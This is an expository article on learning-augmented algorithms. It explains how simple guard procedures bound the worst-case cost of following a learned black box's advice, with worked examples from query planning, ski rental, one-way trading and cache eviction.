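# Using a black-box AI's decisions under worst-case guarantees

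## What it means to guard a black box

A machine-learned system can be the best decision-maker available for a task and still have no limit on how badly it performs on an unfamiliar case. Guarding such a system means putting a simple procedure around it that people can analyse, so that the combination never does worse than a stated bound, whatever the learned part outputs. Computer scientists study the mathematics of this as "learning-augmented algorithms" or "algorithms with predictions", and control engineers and statisticians have their own versions. The difficulty is to limit the damage the learned system can do while keeping the benefit of using it, since ignoring it altogether would lose that benefit.

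Database queries are a good first example. A query specifies what the user wants to know but not how to find it. A component called the planner (or query optimizer) chooses which tables to read first, and the order and method for combining them. Traditional planners rely on hand-built cost estimates, while learned planners train on how long earlier plans took to run. Tao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) write in *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization* that learned planners often make queries two to ten times faster. But some plans are orders of magnitude slower than others, and a learned planner always has some chance of picking a very slow one.

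Averages hide much of this. In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that a learned planner called Balsa failed to beat the ordinary planner of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, on 15 of the 26 test queries (57.7%). Most papers on learned planners report the total time for a whole workload, which can improve substantially even if one daily report goes from two seconds to ten minutes. In *Competitive caching with machine learned advice*, Lykouris and Vassilvitskii (2018) give two reasons to expect learned systems in general to do badly on some individual cases. Training minimises average error, so it may leave a few unusual cases with very large errors. And the usual statistical guarantees hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

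According to Tao and colleagues, most real deployments, including those at Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba, run newly proposed plans offline and store the ones that beat the traditional planner's. When a live query arrives, the database looks for a stored plan and calls the traditional planner if it finds none. The crudest test is to run the new plan with a time limit equal to the traditional plan's running time, and keep it only if it finishes.

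This arrangement has all the parts that matter. The learned planner is the *black box*, a decision-maker whose outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings the safety argument does not use. The plan it proposes is the *advice*, which may be arbitrarily bad. The test-and-store procedure is the *guard*: it accepts, alters or replaces the advice so that a stated bound holds. The traditional planner is the *fallback*, the method that the guard uses when it does not follow the advice. (In most of the theory the fallback has a proven guarantee of its own. A traditional planner has none against the best possible plan, so the promise here is only "no slower than before".)

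*Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization* (2025) promises that no query ever gets slower, but only "absent data shift". If the tables change after a plan is tested, the plan could turn out slower despite having passed. Testing also takes machine time, and untested queries miss out on possible speedups. The design is still worthwhile because queries repeat so often. In the median database on Amazon's Redshift service, 60% of the queries were verbatim repeats.

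The theory is fairly young. Christianson, Handina and Wierman (2022), in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice*, trace it to Mahdian, Nazerzadeh and Saberi (2012), who combined an optimistic algorithm with a worst-case one in *Online Optimization with Uncertain Information* for problems such as allocating online advertisements. They credit Lykouris and Vassilvitskii with the formal vocabulary. Control engineers had an older practice in which a simple backup controller takes over from a more capable one that nobody can fully verify.

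### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Theorists judge a method for making decisions about an unknown future by the ratio of its cost to the cost of the best decisions made with full hindsight. The method's *competitive ratio* is the largest value of this ratio over all possible inputs. A method with competitive ratio 2 never costs more than twice as much as the best decisions in hindsight.

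Now add a forecast. Let $x$ be the true value of the unknown quantity, $y$ the black box's forecast of it, $\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)$ the cost of the guarded system and $\mathrm{OPT}(x)$ the hindsight cost. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define

$$c=\sup_x \frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,x)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}, \qquad r=\sup_{x,y}\frac{\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)}{\mathrm{OPT}(x)}.$$

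The first number, *consistency*, is the worst ratio when the forecast is exactly right. The second, *robustness*, is the worst ratio over all possible forecasts, including those an adversary might choose. *Smoothness* bounds the ratio between these extremes by requiring $\mathrm{ALG}(x,y)\le f(\eta)\cdot\mathrm{OPT}(x)$, where $\eta$ measures the forecast's error and $f$ increases with $\eta$. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, warn against mistaking smoothness for robustness, because if $f$ grows without limit, the ratio may too.

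A walk along a line shows all three. Someone on an endless straight road must find an object an unknown distance to the left or right. With no forecast, the best deterministic plan is to go a little way in one direction, come back, go twice as far in the other, and keep doubling. The walker then covers at most 9 times the direct distance. Now suppose a black box forecasts the object's position. Angelopoulos (2020), in *Online Search With a Hint*, studied searches that use such a hint without trusting it. The rule that Benomar and Perchet analyse makes each trip $b\ge 2$ times as long as the last, and sets the lengths so that one trip turns round exactly at the forecast position. Its consistency is $(b+1)/(b-1)$ and its robustness is $1+2b^2/(b-1)$.

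With $b=5$ and a forecast of 100 metres to the right, the walker goes 0.8 metres left, 4 right, 20 left and then 100 right, returning to the start after each trip. If the object is at 100 metres, the walker covers about 150 metres to reach it, a ratio of 1.5. If the object is at 101 metres, the forecast is off by only 1%, but the walker turns back one metre short, goes 500 metres the other way, returns, and finds it after about 1,351 metres. That is a ratio of 13.4, nearly the worst possible under this rule.

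Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm *brittle* when an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can worsen its performance all the way to its robustness bound. Their simple fix for the line is to stretch the forecast by a random factor before using it, so that the walker tends to overshoot.

| Search rule | Forecast exact | Object 1% beyond the forecast | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, no forecast | up to 9 | up to 9 | 9 |
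| Forecast with $b=2$ | 3 | 8.9 | 9 |
| Forecast with $b=5$ | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| $b=5$, forecast stretched at random | at most 2 on average | at most 2.2 on average | 13.5 |

(The last row uses the strongest stretching that their theorem covers, which doubles the forecast on average.)

In the second row, a perfect forecast cuts the ratio from 9 to 3, and a terrible one doesn't raise it above 9. To improve consistency further, the walker has to give up some robustness. How much consistency the walker can gain depends on what the advice contains. Angelopoulos proved that if the hint is a single bit, such as "left" or "right", no strategy that keeps the worst case at 9 can get its consistency below 5.

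Here $b$ sets the level of trust in the forecast. Most guards have such a parameter, and someone must set it before seeing how the forecast turns out. Zhao and colleagues write it as $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, with smaller $\lambda$ meaning more trust. Papers differ on whether smaller values mean more or less trust, so the direction is worth checking in each one.

With some guards, performance declines gradually as the black box's errors grow. Lykouris and Vassilvitskii give the example of looking up an entry in a sorted list. Binary search on a million entries takes about 20 probes. If a learned model predicts the entry's position, the search can instead start there and move outward in doubling steps until it has boxed the entry in. When the prediction is off by $\varepsilon$ places, this takes roughly $2\log_2\varepsilon$ probes. That is about 6 probes for an error of 8 places,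 about 20 for an error of a thousand, and about 40 for a prediction at the wrong end of the list, which is the worst case and takes twice as many probes as binary search.

Smoothness results are harder to compare with one another than the other two kinds, because someone has to choose how to measure error. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (2026) objects that researchers each choose their own measure, which makes results incomparable and allows measures that favor the algorithm being studied.

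### Two meanings of consistency

The definition of consistency above compares the guarded system with the hindsight optimum and applies only when the advice is perfect. Christianson and colleagues instead call a guarded system $c$-consistent if its cost never exceeds $c$ times the cost of *following the advice*, however good or bad the advice is.

Suppose the hindsight cost of a task is 100 and following the advice would cost 120. A guard with consistency 1.1 in the second sense has a cost of at most 132. Consistency 1.1 in the first sense gives no bound here because the advice is not perfect, so only the guard's robustness bound applies, plus a smoothness bound if anyone has proved one. The second sense implies the first, because the cost of following perfect advice equals the hindsight cost, but the first does not imply the second.

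The second sense is the stronger promise, and it is the natural one when the black box proposes actions. It fits less well when the black box only issues forecasts, because a forecast has no cost until someone defines what following it means.

The second sense also suggests a recipe for building guards. Christianson and colleagues look for procedures that satisfy

$$C_{\text{guarded}}\le \min\{\,c\cdot C_{\text{advice}},\; r\cdot C_{\text{fallback}}\,\}$$

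on every input. If the fallback is itself within a factor of 3 of hindsight, and $r=2$, then the guarded system is within a factor of 6 of hindsight no matter what the black box does. Nobody has to know how either component works inside.

### Why consistency is not average performance

Consistency is a bound for when the forecast is exactly right, and robustness is a bound that holds however wrong it is. Neither accounts for how often the forecast is right, so they shouldn't be read as results for a normal day and a bad one. In the line search, suppose the forecast is exactly right a fraction $q$ of the time and wrong in the most damaging way otherwise. The bounds then average $1.5q+13.5(1-q)$ for $b=5$ and $3q+9(1-q)$ for $b=2$. The $b=5$ rule trusts the forecast more and has half the consistency bound, but its average bound is lower only if the forecast is right more than three quarters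 of the time.

The three-quarters requirement is demanding because advice counts as right only if it is accurate to the centimetre or wrong in the harmless direction. A model that always forecasts 1% short would score very well on any accuracy chart, yet it would give the $b=5$ walker nearly the worst-case result every time. The average therefore depends as much on how fast performance drops when the advice is slightly off as on how often the advice is good, and the consistency figure measures neither.

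In one-way trading, where a trader converts money from one currency to another as the exchange rate moves, every algorithm with the best possible trade-off between consistency and robustness is brittle. Better smoothness also doesn't guarantee better average performance. In the ski-rental problem (whether to keep renting or to buy, for a season of unknown length), Benomar and Perchet found a family of rules with the same consistency and robustness but different smoothness, and the smoothest rule did worse on average.

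Angelopoulos, Dürr and Melidi (2025), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, propose judging an algorithm by its performance across the whole range of possible errors, not only at the two ends. One of their measures is the distance, across that range, between the algorithm and an ideal one that knows the input but must respect the same robustness bound. Another, borrowed from finance, averages performance over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. Widening that share to all outcomes gives the plain average, and narrowing it gives the worst case. This seems a sensible way to choose a setting if someone has a reasonable idea of how the forecast errs. Often nobody does, which is why there is a worst-case bound.

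### Why tossing a coin is not a guard

An obvious, simple guard is to choose at random between the black box and the fallback. This looks fine when the black box's advice is perfect. If the fallback has a competitive ratio of 3 and each is chosen with probability 1/2, the expected ratio is 2.

With bad advice it falls apart. Let the guard use the fallback with probability $\lambda$ and the black box otherwise. The expected cost is

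$$(1-\lambda)\,C_{\text{black box}}+\lambda\, C_{\text{fallback}}.$$

Suppose the fallback never costs more than 200, and the guard follows the black box only one time in a hundred. If the black box makes a choice that costs a million, the expected cost is at least 10,000. If the black box's cost has no upper limit, neither does the expected cost. Following the black box less often only means that its choice must cost more to produce the same expected cost. Zhao and colleagues state that, in general, every mixture that gives the black box some positive probability is non-robust when the black box's cost is unbounded.

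The argument depends on losses being unbounded. Mixing does work when the aim is to collect a reward that cannot drop below zero. *Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) treats a problem of this kind, in which a decision-maker sees random values one after another and may keep only one. If the fallback secures at least half of the best value in expectation, using a fair coin to choose between the fallback and the black box still secures at least a quarter, because the black box can't earn less than zero.

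When a bad decision wastes time or other resources, a guard has to stop it early. A database can do this with a time limit. If it stops the learned plan after ten seconds and switches to the traditional plan, the query takes at most ten seconds longer than it would have with the traditional plan alone. This works because a half-finished query does no harm and the database can start again, which isn't true of many other decisions.

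### Four kinds of guarantee

The guarantees so far have all been *bounds on cost*. They allow mistakes but limit their total cost, compared with the best choice in hindsight or with the fallback. They suit cases where costs add up and no single error is irreparable.

An aircraft needs a different kind of guarantee, since no ratio makes up for hitting the ground. The useful guarantee is that the aircraft stays within a set of safe states. Engineers look for an *invariant set*, which the system never leaves while the fallback is in charge, and the guard hands control to the fallback before the black box can take the system out of that set. The proof relies on a model of how the system moves and holds only where that model is accurate. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the aircraft reaches its destination, so one that circles safely until it has to land still satisfies it.

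A system that answers questions may have no such set and no sensible hindsight cost. A guard can instead offer a *bound on error frequency*, for example that at most 5% of the answers it lets through are wrong. This bound assumes exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, so that past cases are a fair sample for the next one. It applies to the long run of answers, so any particular answer may still be wrong, and the bound does not limit how much harm a wrong answer does.

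The last kind of guard is a *check on each answer*. Some answers are much easier to verify than to find, and the clearest example is a mathematical proof in a formal language. The guard blocks every answer that fails the check, so it works regardless of how the black box finds its answers or how often it is wrong, as long as the check tests for what people actually want. The database guard is of this kind. It tests a plan's running time, but a plan that passed on last month's tables may still run very slowly on today's.

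## Renting or buying with an untrusted forecast

Ski rental is simple enough to solve by hand, and it was one of the first problems for which researchers proved that a guard has both consistency and robustness. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $B$, without knowing how long the season will last. In hindsight, the best decision for a season of $x$ days is to buy on the first morning if $x \ge B$ and otherwise rent throughout, which costs $\min\{B,x\}$.

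Many practical decisions have this form. A company can pay for cloud servers as it uses them or reserve them for a year. An idle processor can stay awake, which continuously uses a little power, or go to sleep, which uses a fixed amount of power to go to sleep and wake up again.

Without a forecast, a deterministic rule just sets a day $t$ on which to buy. The worst season ends on that day, so the skier uses the new skis only once and spends $t-1+B$ in total. If $t\le B$, renting throughout would have cost $t$, so the ratio is $1+(B-1)/t$, which is smallest at $t=B$. If $t>B$, the best cost in hindsight is $B$, and the ratio is at least 2. The best choice is therefore to buy on day $B$. This *break-even* rule has a competitive ratio of $2-1/B$, or roughly 2.

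A skier can do better on average by picking the purchase day at random. Karlin and colleagues showed in 1994 that the best probability distribution, which covers days 1 to $B$ and favours later days, has a worst-case expected ratio of about $e/(e-1)\approx 1.58$.

### Adding a forecast

Suppose a black box forecasts a season of $y$ days. A skier who trusted it completely would buy on the first morning if $y\ge B$ and otherwise never buy. This is optimal when the forecast is right. But if $y<B$ and the season turns out to be long, the skier keeps renting, and the total rent can grow without limit.

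Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper, proposed a compromise with a trust parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

- If $y\ge B$, buy at the start of day $\lambda B$, rounded up.
- If $y<B$, buy at the start of day $B/\lambda$, rounded up.

If the forecast is for a long season, the skier buys early, though not on the first day. If it is for a short season, the skier waits longer but still buys if the season goes on long enough.

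The consistency is $1+\lambda$. When a long forecast is right, the skier pays at most $\lambda B$ in rent and then $B$ for the skis, while the best cost in hindsight is $B$. When a short forecast is right, the season ends before the purchase day and the skier pays the best cost in hindsight.

The robustness is $1+1/\lambda$. After a long forecast, the worst season again ends on the purchase day. Ignoring rounding, the skier has then paid less than $\lambda B+B$, while renting all season would have cost $\lambda B$, so the ratio is at most $1+1/\lambda$. After a short forecast, the worst season lasts until at least day $B/\lambda$. The skier then pays at most $B/\lambda+B$, while buying at once would have cost $B$, which gives the same ratio.

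With $B=100$ and $\lambda=1/2$, the purchase days are 50 and 200:

| Forecast | Actual season | Hindsight cost | Guarded rule | Break-even rule | Forecast believed completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | 100 | 149 | 199 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 300 | 50 | 50 | 149 | 50 | 100 |
| 60 | 200 | 100 | 299 | 199 | 200 |
| 300 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 60 | 5,000 | 100 | 299 | 199 | 5,000 |

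The third and fourth rows are the guarded rule's worst cases, with ratios of 2.98 and 2.99. Trusting the forecast completely costs less even there, although the forecast is badly wrong. The guarded rule is cheaper only in the last two rows, where the error is extreme. The guard also costs the skier an extra 49 in every long season that the black box forecasts correctly. When the forecast is wrong, the guarded rule can cost more than ignoring the forecast.

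Kumar and colleagues also bounded the ratio for errors in between:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ALG}}{\mathrm{OPT}}\le\min\left\{1+\frac1\lambda,\;\; 1+\lambda+\frac{|x-y|}{(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{OPT}}\right\}.$$

With $\lambda=1/2$ and a hindsight cost of 100, a forecast that is off by five days raises the bound only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.6.

In simulations with $B=100$, Kumar and colleagues drew season lengths uniformly from 1 to 400 days and added random noise to produce the forecasts. The deterministic rule with $\lambda=1/2$ had a lower average ratio than the best forecast-free lottery until the noise had a standard deviation of about 200 days. The rule tolerated such large errors partly because many seasons were far from the 100-day threshold, so a forecast could be off by 100 days and still lead to the right decision.

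### Why no deterministic rule does better on both counts

Setting $\lambda$ to 1/4 gives consistency 1.25 and robustness 5, and setting it to 1/10 gives 1.1 and 11. It is natural to wonder if a cleverer rule could escape this trade-off. Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, showed that no deterministic rule can, once $B$ is large. (They note that two earlier papers contain the same bound.)

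The proof needs only one forecast, for a season longer than $(1+\lambda)B$ days. Take any deterministic rule with consistency $1+\lambda$, and let $t$ be the day the skier buys after hearing this forecast.

If the purchase day $t$ came after day $B$, the skier's cost would exceed the consistency bound of $(1+\lambda)B$ even with a correct forecast. The skier would either rent for the whole season, at a cost above $(1+\lambda)B$, or rent for at least $B$ days and then buy, at a cost of at least $2B$. So $t$ is at most $B$, and the cost under a correct forecast is $t-1+B$. Keeping this cost within $(1+\lambda)B$ requires $t\le\lambda B+1$.

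Now let the season end on day $t$. The ratio is

$$\frac{t-1+B}{t}=1+\frac{B-1}{t}\ge 1+\frac{B-1}{\lambda B+1},$$

which approaches $1+1/\lambda$ as $B$ grows. For $B=100$ and $\lambda=1/2$ it is 2.94, so the 2.99 in the table leaves a sliver of room for improvement, which comes from rounding.

The proof works because the long season and the short one look identical until day $t$. Under any rule, the skier has to buy early to benefit from a correct forecast, before there is any evidence from the season about whether the forecast is right.

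### What randomization changes

Choosing the purchase day at random does improve the trade-off. The guarded lottery of Kumar and colleagues works like the forecast-free lottery, except that the last possible purchase day is about $\lambda B$ after a long forecast and $B/\lambda$ after a short one. Wei and Zhang proved that any lottery with robustness $\gamma$ has a consistency of at least $\gamma\ln(1+1/(\gamma-1))$, and the guarded lottery essentially achieves this for large $B$. They treated the probability of buying on each day as an unknown, which makes consistency and robustness linear constraints, and solved the resulting linear program by hand.

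| Robustness | Best consistency, deterministic | Best consistency, randomized |
|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | impossible | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

With a worst case of 2, a deterministic rule gets no benefit from the forecast, but a randomized rule can lower its consistency to 1.39.

But these are bounds on expected cost, and they assume that the length of the season doesn't depend on the draw. With $B=100$ and a long forecast, the lottery with robustness of about 3 has a 2% chance of buying on the first day. If it does and the season lasts one day, the skier pays 100 instead of 1. The deterministic rule with $\lambda=1/2$ keeps the cost within three times the hindsight cost in every season. The lottery can be a reasonable choice when the decision is made thousands of times a day, as in a processor, but may not be when it is made only once.

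The 2018 paper was corrected after Chenyang Xu found a mistake in its proof of this lottery's robustness. The repaired bound is larger by a factor of $1+1/B$. The increase is only 1% at $B=100$, but a worst-case guarantee depends on a correct proof.

### When a tiny error wipes out the advantage

A rule is *Pareto-optimal* if no other rule has better consistency without worse robustness, or the reverse. The deterministic ski-rental rule is Pareto-optimal for large $B$ and also performs well when the forecast is slightly wrong. In one-way trading, the currency problem from the previous section, no Pareto-optimal rule performs well under small forecast errors.

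A trader has some dollars to convert to euros and sees exchange rates one at a time. Each rate lies between 1 and a known maximum $M$. The sequence may end at any time, and the trader must then convert any remaining dollars at the last rate. In hindsight, the best choice would have been to convert everything at the highest rate, which the black box tries to forecast.

With $M=100$, the best rule without a forecast has a competitive ratio of about 3.63. Suppose the trader accepts a robustness of 4 in the hope of doing better when the forecast is right. The trader gets the best consistency by saving as many dollars as possible for the forecast peak. As the rate rises, the trader converts only enough to keep the ratio at 4 in case the rate collapses to 1.

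Suppose the trader has 100 dollars, the forecast peak is 67.8, and the rate climbs steadily. Just before the peak, the trader has converted 78 dollars for about 1,670 euros. If the rate reaches 67.8, the other 22 dollars bring in another 1,520, for a total of about 3,190 euros. Converting all 100 dollars at the peak would have brought in 6,780, so the ratio is 2.1. If the rate instead peaks at 67.7 and collapses, the last 22 dollars bring in 22 euros and the ratio is 4. The forecast was off by only about 0.15%, but the trader would have done better without it.

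In *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that this happens with every Pareto-optimal rule. They also simulated the rule from *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (2021) with a forecast of 67.8, and its ratio rose to 4 when the true peak was just below the forecast.

Their remedy is to let the user choose in advance how performance should depend on the forecast's error. The user divides the possible peaks into bands and sets the largest acceptable ratio for each, in what they call a *profile*. A trader might ask for a low ratio whenever the peak is within 10% of the forecast and accept a ratio of up to 4 elsewhere. An algorithm then checks whether any trading rule can meet the profile and, if so, produces one.

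Elenter and colleagues compared the profile rule with the 2021 rule on 100 artificial rate sequences whose peaks were within 10% of the forecast. The profile rule did 20% to 50% better when the peak fell short of the forecast and 10% to 20% worse when the peak exceeded it, for an average gain of 22%. It also did worse when the forecast was exactly right, which was unavoidable because the 2021 rule is Pareto-optimal. That seems a good trade, since real forecasts are almost never exactly right.

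Brittleness is easier to avoid when the trader must convert everything at a single rate, a problem called one-max search. Benomar and Perchet showed that the Pareto-optimal rule from 2021 is brittle here too, and that their fix for the line search also works here, though it reduces consistency somewhat. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (2025) then gave deterministic rules that are both smooth and Pareto-optimal. So whether a Pareto-optimal rule is brittle depends on the problem and the particular rule.

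### How much to trust the forecast

The simplest way to set $\lambda$ is to start from the worst outcome that the skier can bear. If that is four times the hindsight cost, then $1+1/\lambda=4$, so $\lambda=1/3$, and a correct forecast leads to at most 1.33 times the hindsight cost. This requires no opinion about the black box, which is its attraction. It also throws information away, because the skier gives the same trust to every forecast, including those about which the black box itself is unsure. (When the same decision recurs, a guard can also adjust to the errors it has seen, as some caches do.)

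Many models attach a probability to each forecast. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, used this to set the level of trust separately for each season. Let $v$ be the forecast probability that the season lasts more than $B$ days, and suppose that it is *calibrated*, meaning that among all seasons with a forecast of 90%, say, 90% really are that long. If the skier rents for $k<B$ days and then buys, the ratio is at most $1+k/B$ in a long season and $1+B/k$ in a short one. The expected ratio is therefore at most

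$$1+v\,\frac{k}{B}+(1-v)\,\frac{B}{k}.$$

This bound is smallest at $k=B\sqrt{(1-v)/v}$, where it equals $1+2\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Under the break-even rule, short seasons cost nothing extra, and the expected ratio is at most $1+v$. The two bounds are equal at $v=4/5$.

The skier should ignore the forecast unless it gives at least an 80% chance of a long season. With $B=100$, the skier rents for 33 days before buying if the chance is 90%, and for 10 days if it is 99%. The expected ratio never exceeds 1.8. Shen and colleagues proved that no deterministic rule has a better general guarantee at any value of $v$.

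The 80% threshold is higher than most people would guess. It is this high because waiting until day $B$ can at worst double the cost, while buying early can multiply it many times over if the season is short.

Calibration is a statistical property, though, and a model may lose it on unfamiliar inputs. If the black box reports a probability of 1, the skier buys immediately under the formula and loses the worst-case protection. Shen and colleagues therefore add an allowance $\alpha$ for calibration error and rent for $B\sqrt{(1-v+\alpha)/(v+\alpha)}$ days before buying. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $B=100$, the skier never buys before about day 22, and the worst ratio is 5.6 even if the probabilities are nonsense. With $\alpha=0.01$, the worst ratio is 11. A larger allowance gives better protection but worse expected performance, so someone still has to choose $\alpha$, much as with $\lambda$.

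Shen and colleagues tested the method on records from Citi Bike, where a rider can pay by the length of the ride or buy a day pass. They treated the length of each ride as the length of the season and tried a range of break-even points. With advice from a small neural network, their rule often had a lower average ratio than the break-even rule and two earlier methods that use forecasts, but the ranking depended on the break-even point.

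Another approach keeps $\lambda$ but makes more use of the number in the forecast. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, noticed that the 2018 rule takes some unnecessary risks. After a short forecast, the rule has the skier wait until day $B/\lambda$ to buy. Waiting only until day $B$ is just as good when the forecast is right, and it lowers the worst-case ratio from $1+1/\lambda$ to about 2.

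Li and colleagues also changed the rule for forecasts slightly above $B$. With $B=100$, $\lambda=1/2$ and a forecast of 120 days, the 2018 rule has the skier buy on day 50, which costs 149 if the forecast is right. Under the new rule, the skier rents for all 120 days and buys only if the season continues. This costs 120 if the forecast is right, and the worst ratio falls from 2.98 to 2.2. The new rule goes back to buying on day 50 only for forecasts of 150 days or more. That threshold fits the lower bound, whose proof used a forecast longer than $(1+\lambda)B$ days, which is 150 in this example.

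The new rule looks better on both measures, but it is more sensitive to small forecast errors. If the forecast is 99 days and the season lasts 100, the skier buys on the final day and pays 199, while the 2018 rule would have cost 100. If the forecast is 120 days and the season lasts 121, the new rule costs 220 and the 2018 rule costs 149. In both cases, an error of one day gives the new rule its worst possible ratio for that forecast.

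Li and colleagues found that their rule had a lower average ratio than both the 2018 rule and the break-even rule in simulations. However, the forecasts in that test were either exactly right or had noise with a standard deviation of 500 days, so near misses were rare. A weather model that is usually off by a day or two would be a harder test. Li and colleagues do give an error-tolerant version for one-max search, which for many forecasts accepts a price slightly below the predicted peak.

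They also tried a randomized version on a smartphone's idle periods, with four power states to choose from. It had the lowest ratios except when the forecasts were very good, in which case trusting them completely was better.

Two papers from 2026 replace the single number with a probability distribution over season lengths. Suppose the season will last either 20 days or 400, with equal probability, and $B=100$. A skier who knows only the average, 210 days, and uses $\lambda=1/2$ will buy on day 50, at an expected cost of 84.5. A skier who knows the distribution can rent for 20 days and buy on day 21 if the season is still going, at an expected cost of 70. But if the distribution is wrong and the season ends on day 21, this skier pays 120 instead of 21.

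*Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) limits this risk with a rule whose expected ratio is at most $1+1/\lambda-1/B$ however wrong the distribution is. For $B=100$ and $\lambda=1/2$, this bound is 2.99, the same as the worst case in the table above. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) measures the extra cost in money instead of as a ratio, and finds a similar trade-off. A rule that keeps the extra cost to order $\sqrt B$ when the distribution is right risks an extra cost of order $B\log B$ when it is wrong.

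## Cache eviction: overriding a learned policy only when it errs

In ski rental, the skier has to commit before there is any evidence of whether the forecast is right. A cache makes thousands of decisions in a row, and a bad one soon causes a delay that a better one would have avoided. A guard can therefore follow the black box until it detects a mistake, and override it only then.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of items from a larger, slower one. In the standard model, it has room for $k$ items (*pages*) of equal size. A request for a page already in the cache is a *hit*. Any other request is a *miss*, and the cache must load the page, evicting another if it is full. The only decision is which page to evict, and performance is measured by the number of misses.

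László Belady found in 1966 that the best rule is to evict the page whose next request is furthest in the future. Future requests are usually unknown, so many caches use LRU ("least recently used"), which evicts the page that has gone longest without a request. LRU has a competitive ratio of $k$, and no deterministic rule has a lower one. Randomized rules can do much better. Their best possible expected ratio is $H_k=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1k$, which grows roughly as fast as the logarithm of $k$ and is about 5.2 for $k=100$.

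The simplest learned policy, BlindOracle, evicts the page with the furthest *predicted* next request. With perfect predictions this is Belady's rule, so its consistency is 1. With bad predictions it has no worst-case bound. Suppose a three-page cache holds A, B and C, and the program requests D, B, C, D, B, C and so on, never returning to A. Evicting A when D arrives is best, because only that first request misses. But if the black box always predicts that A will be needed soon and that the page actually needed next will be needed last, BlindOracle evicts B to load D, C to load B, and D to load C. This cycle repeats, so every request misses. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example to prove that blindly following predictions has unbounded robustness.

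### Two earlier remedies

One remedy builds the predictions into a classical randomized rule called Marker. Marker protects every page as soon as the program requests it, and evicts unprotected pages at random. If every page is protected when it needs to evict one, it removes all protection and starts again. PredictiveMarker, from the 2018 paper by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii, lets the black box choose among the unprotected pages. One eviction can cause a later miss, which causes another eviction, and so on. When such a chain grows longer than $H_k$, PredictiveMarker goes back to random choices. LMarker, a 2020 variant by Dhruv Rohatgi, follows the black box only once per chain.

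These rules have good worst-case bounds, but the protection can cause extra misses even when the predictions are right. Suppose the cache holds A, B and C at the start of a phase, and the program requests X, Y, A and B, in that order, then stops. The best plan is to load X in place of C and then Y in place of X. This plan has two misses. But Marker has just protected X, so Y has to replace A or B, which causes a third miss. Because of cases like this, no rule that keeps Marker's protection can guarantee a consistency below 2.

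The other remedy is to switch between policies. In 2020 Alexander Wei combined BlindOracle with LRU by tracking how many misses each would have had so far and following the one with fewer. The combination never has more than about twice the misses of the better policy. This is the recipe from the first section with both factors equal to 2. Since LRU is within a factor of $k$ of the optimum, the combination is 2-consistent and $2k$-robust.

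This comparison is slow to detect mistakes. LRU can itself have up to $k$ times as many misses as necessary, so the black box can make many mistakes before its total exceeds LRU's. An early lead delays detection further. If the black box has 10,000 fewer misses than LRU in the morning, it can have nearly 10,000 more than LRU in the afternoon before the guard intervenes.

| Method | Perfect predictions | Any predictions | Any predictions, $k=100$ |
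|---|---|---|---|
| BlindOracle alone | 1 | no limit | no limit |
| PredictiveMarker | 2 | $4H_k$ | 20.7 |
| LMarker | 4 | $2H_k+4$ | 14.4 |
| BlindOracle with LRU | 2 | $2k$ | 200 |
| BlindOracle with Marker | 2 | $4H_k-2$ | 18.7 |
| GUARD | 1 | $2H_k+2$ | 12.4 |

The last row is the method of Chen and colleagues. Most of the drop from 200 to 12.4 comes from randomization. LRU is deterministic, and no deterministic guard can have robustness below $k$. Replacing LRU with Marker, which is randomized, lowers the bound to 18.7. GUARD combines a somewhat lower bound with a consistency of exactly 1, a combination that the trade-off curve for ski rental rules out.

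(One earlier method, published in 2024 by Karim Abdel Sadek and Marek Eliáš, also has a consistency of 1 and a worst case that grows only with the logarithm of $k$. But at every miss it recomputes the best decisions for the whole sequence so far, which is too slow for a working cache.)

### How GUARD works

GUARD divides time into phases. It keeps a set $U$ of old unrequested pages, which were in the cache when the phase began and which the program has not requested since. It also records which pages it has evicted during the phase and which are currently protected. At the start $U$ is empty, and GUARD only loads pages until the cache first fills.

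After that, it handles each request for a page $p$ as follows:

1. If $p$ is in the cache, GUARD removes $p$ from $U$ (if it is there) and does nothing else.
2. If $p$ is missing and $U$ is empty, a new phase begins. GUARD lifts all protection, clears its record of evictions and puts every page now in the cache into $U$.
3. If $p$ is missing and GUARD evicted it earlier *in the same phase*, this is the error signal. GUARD ignores the black box, evicts a page chosen uniformly at random from $U$, and protects $p$ until the phase ends.
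4. If $p$ is missing and there is no error signal, the black box chooses which unprotected page to evict.
5. After either kind of eviction, GUARD removes the evicted page from $U$ if it was there, and loads $p$.

GUARD, unlike Marker, protects a page only after evicting it proves to be a mistake. It also doesn't require information about how any other policy would have done, unlike the switching method. Its bookkeeping takes constant time per request.

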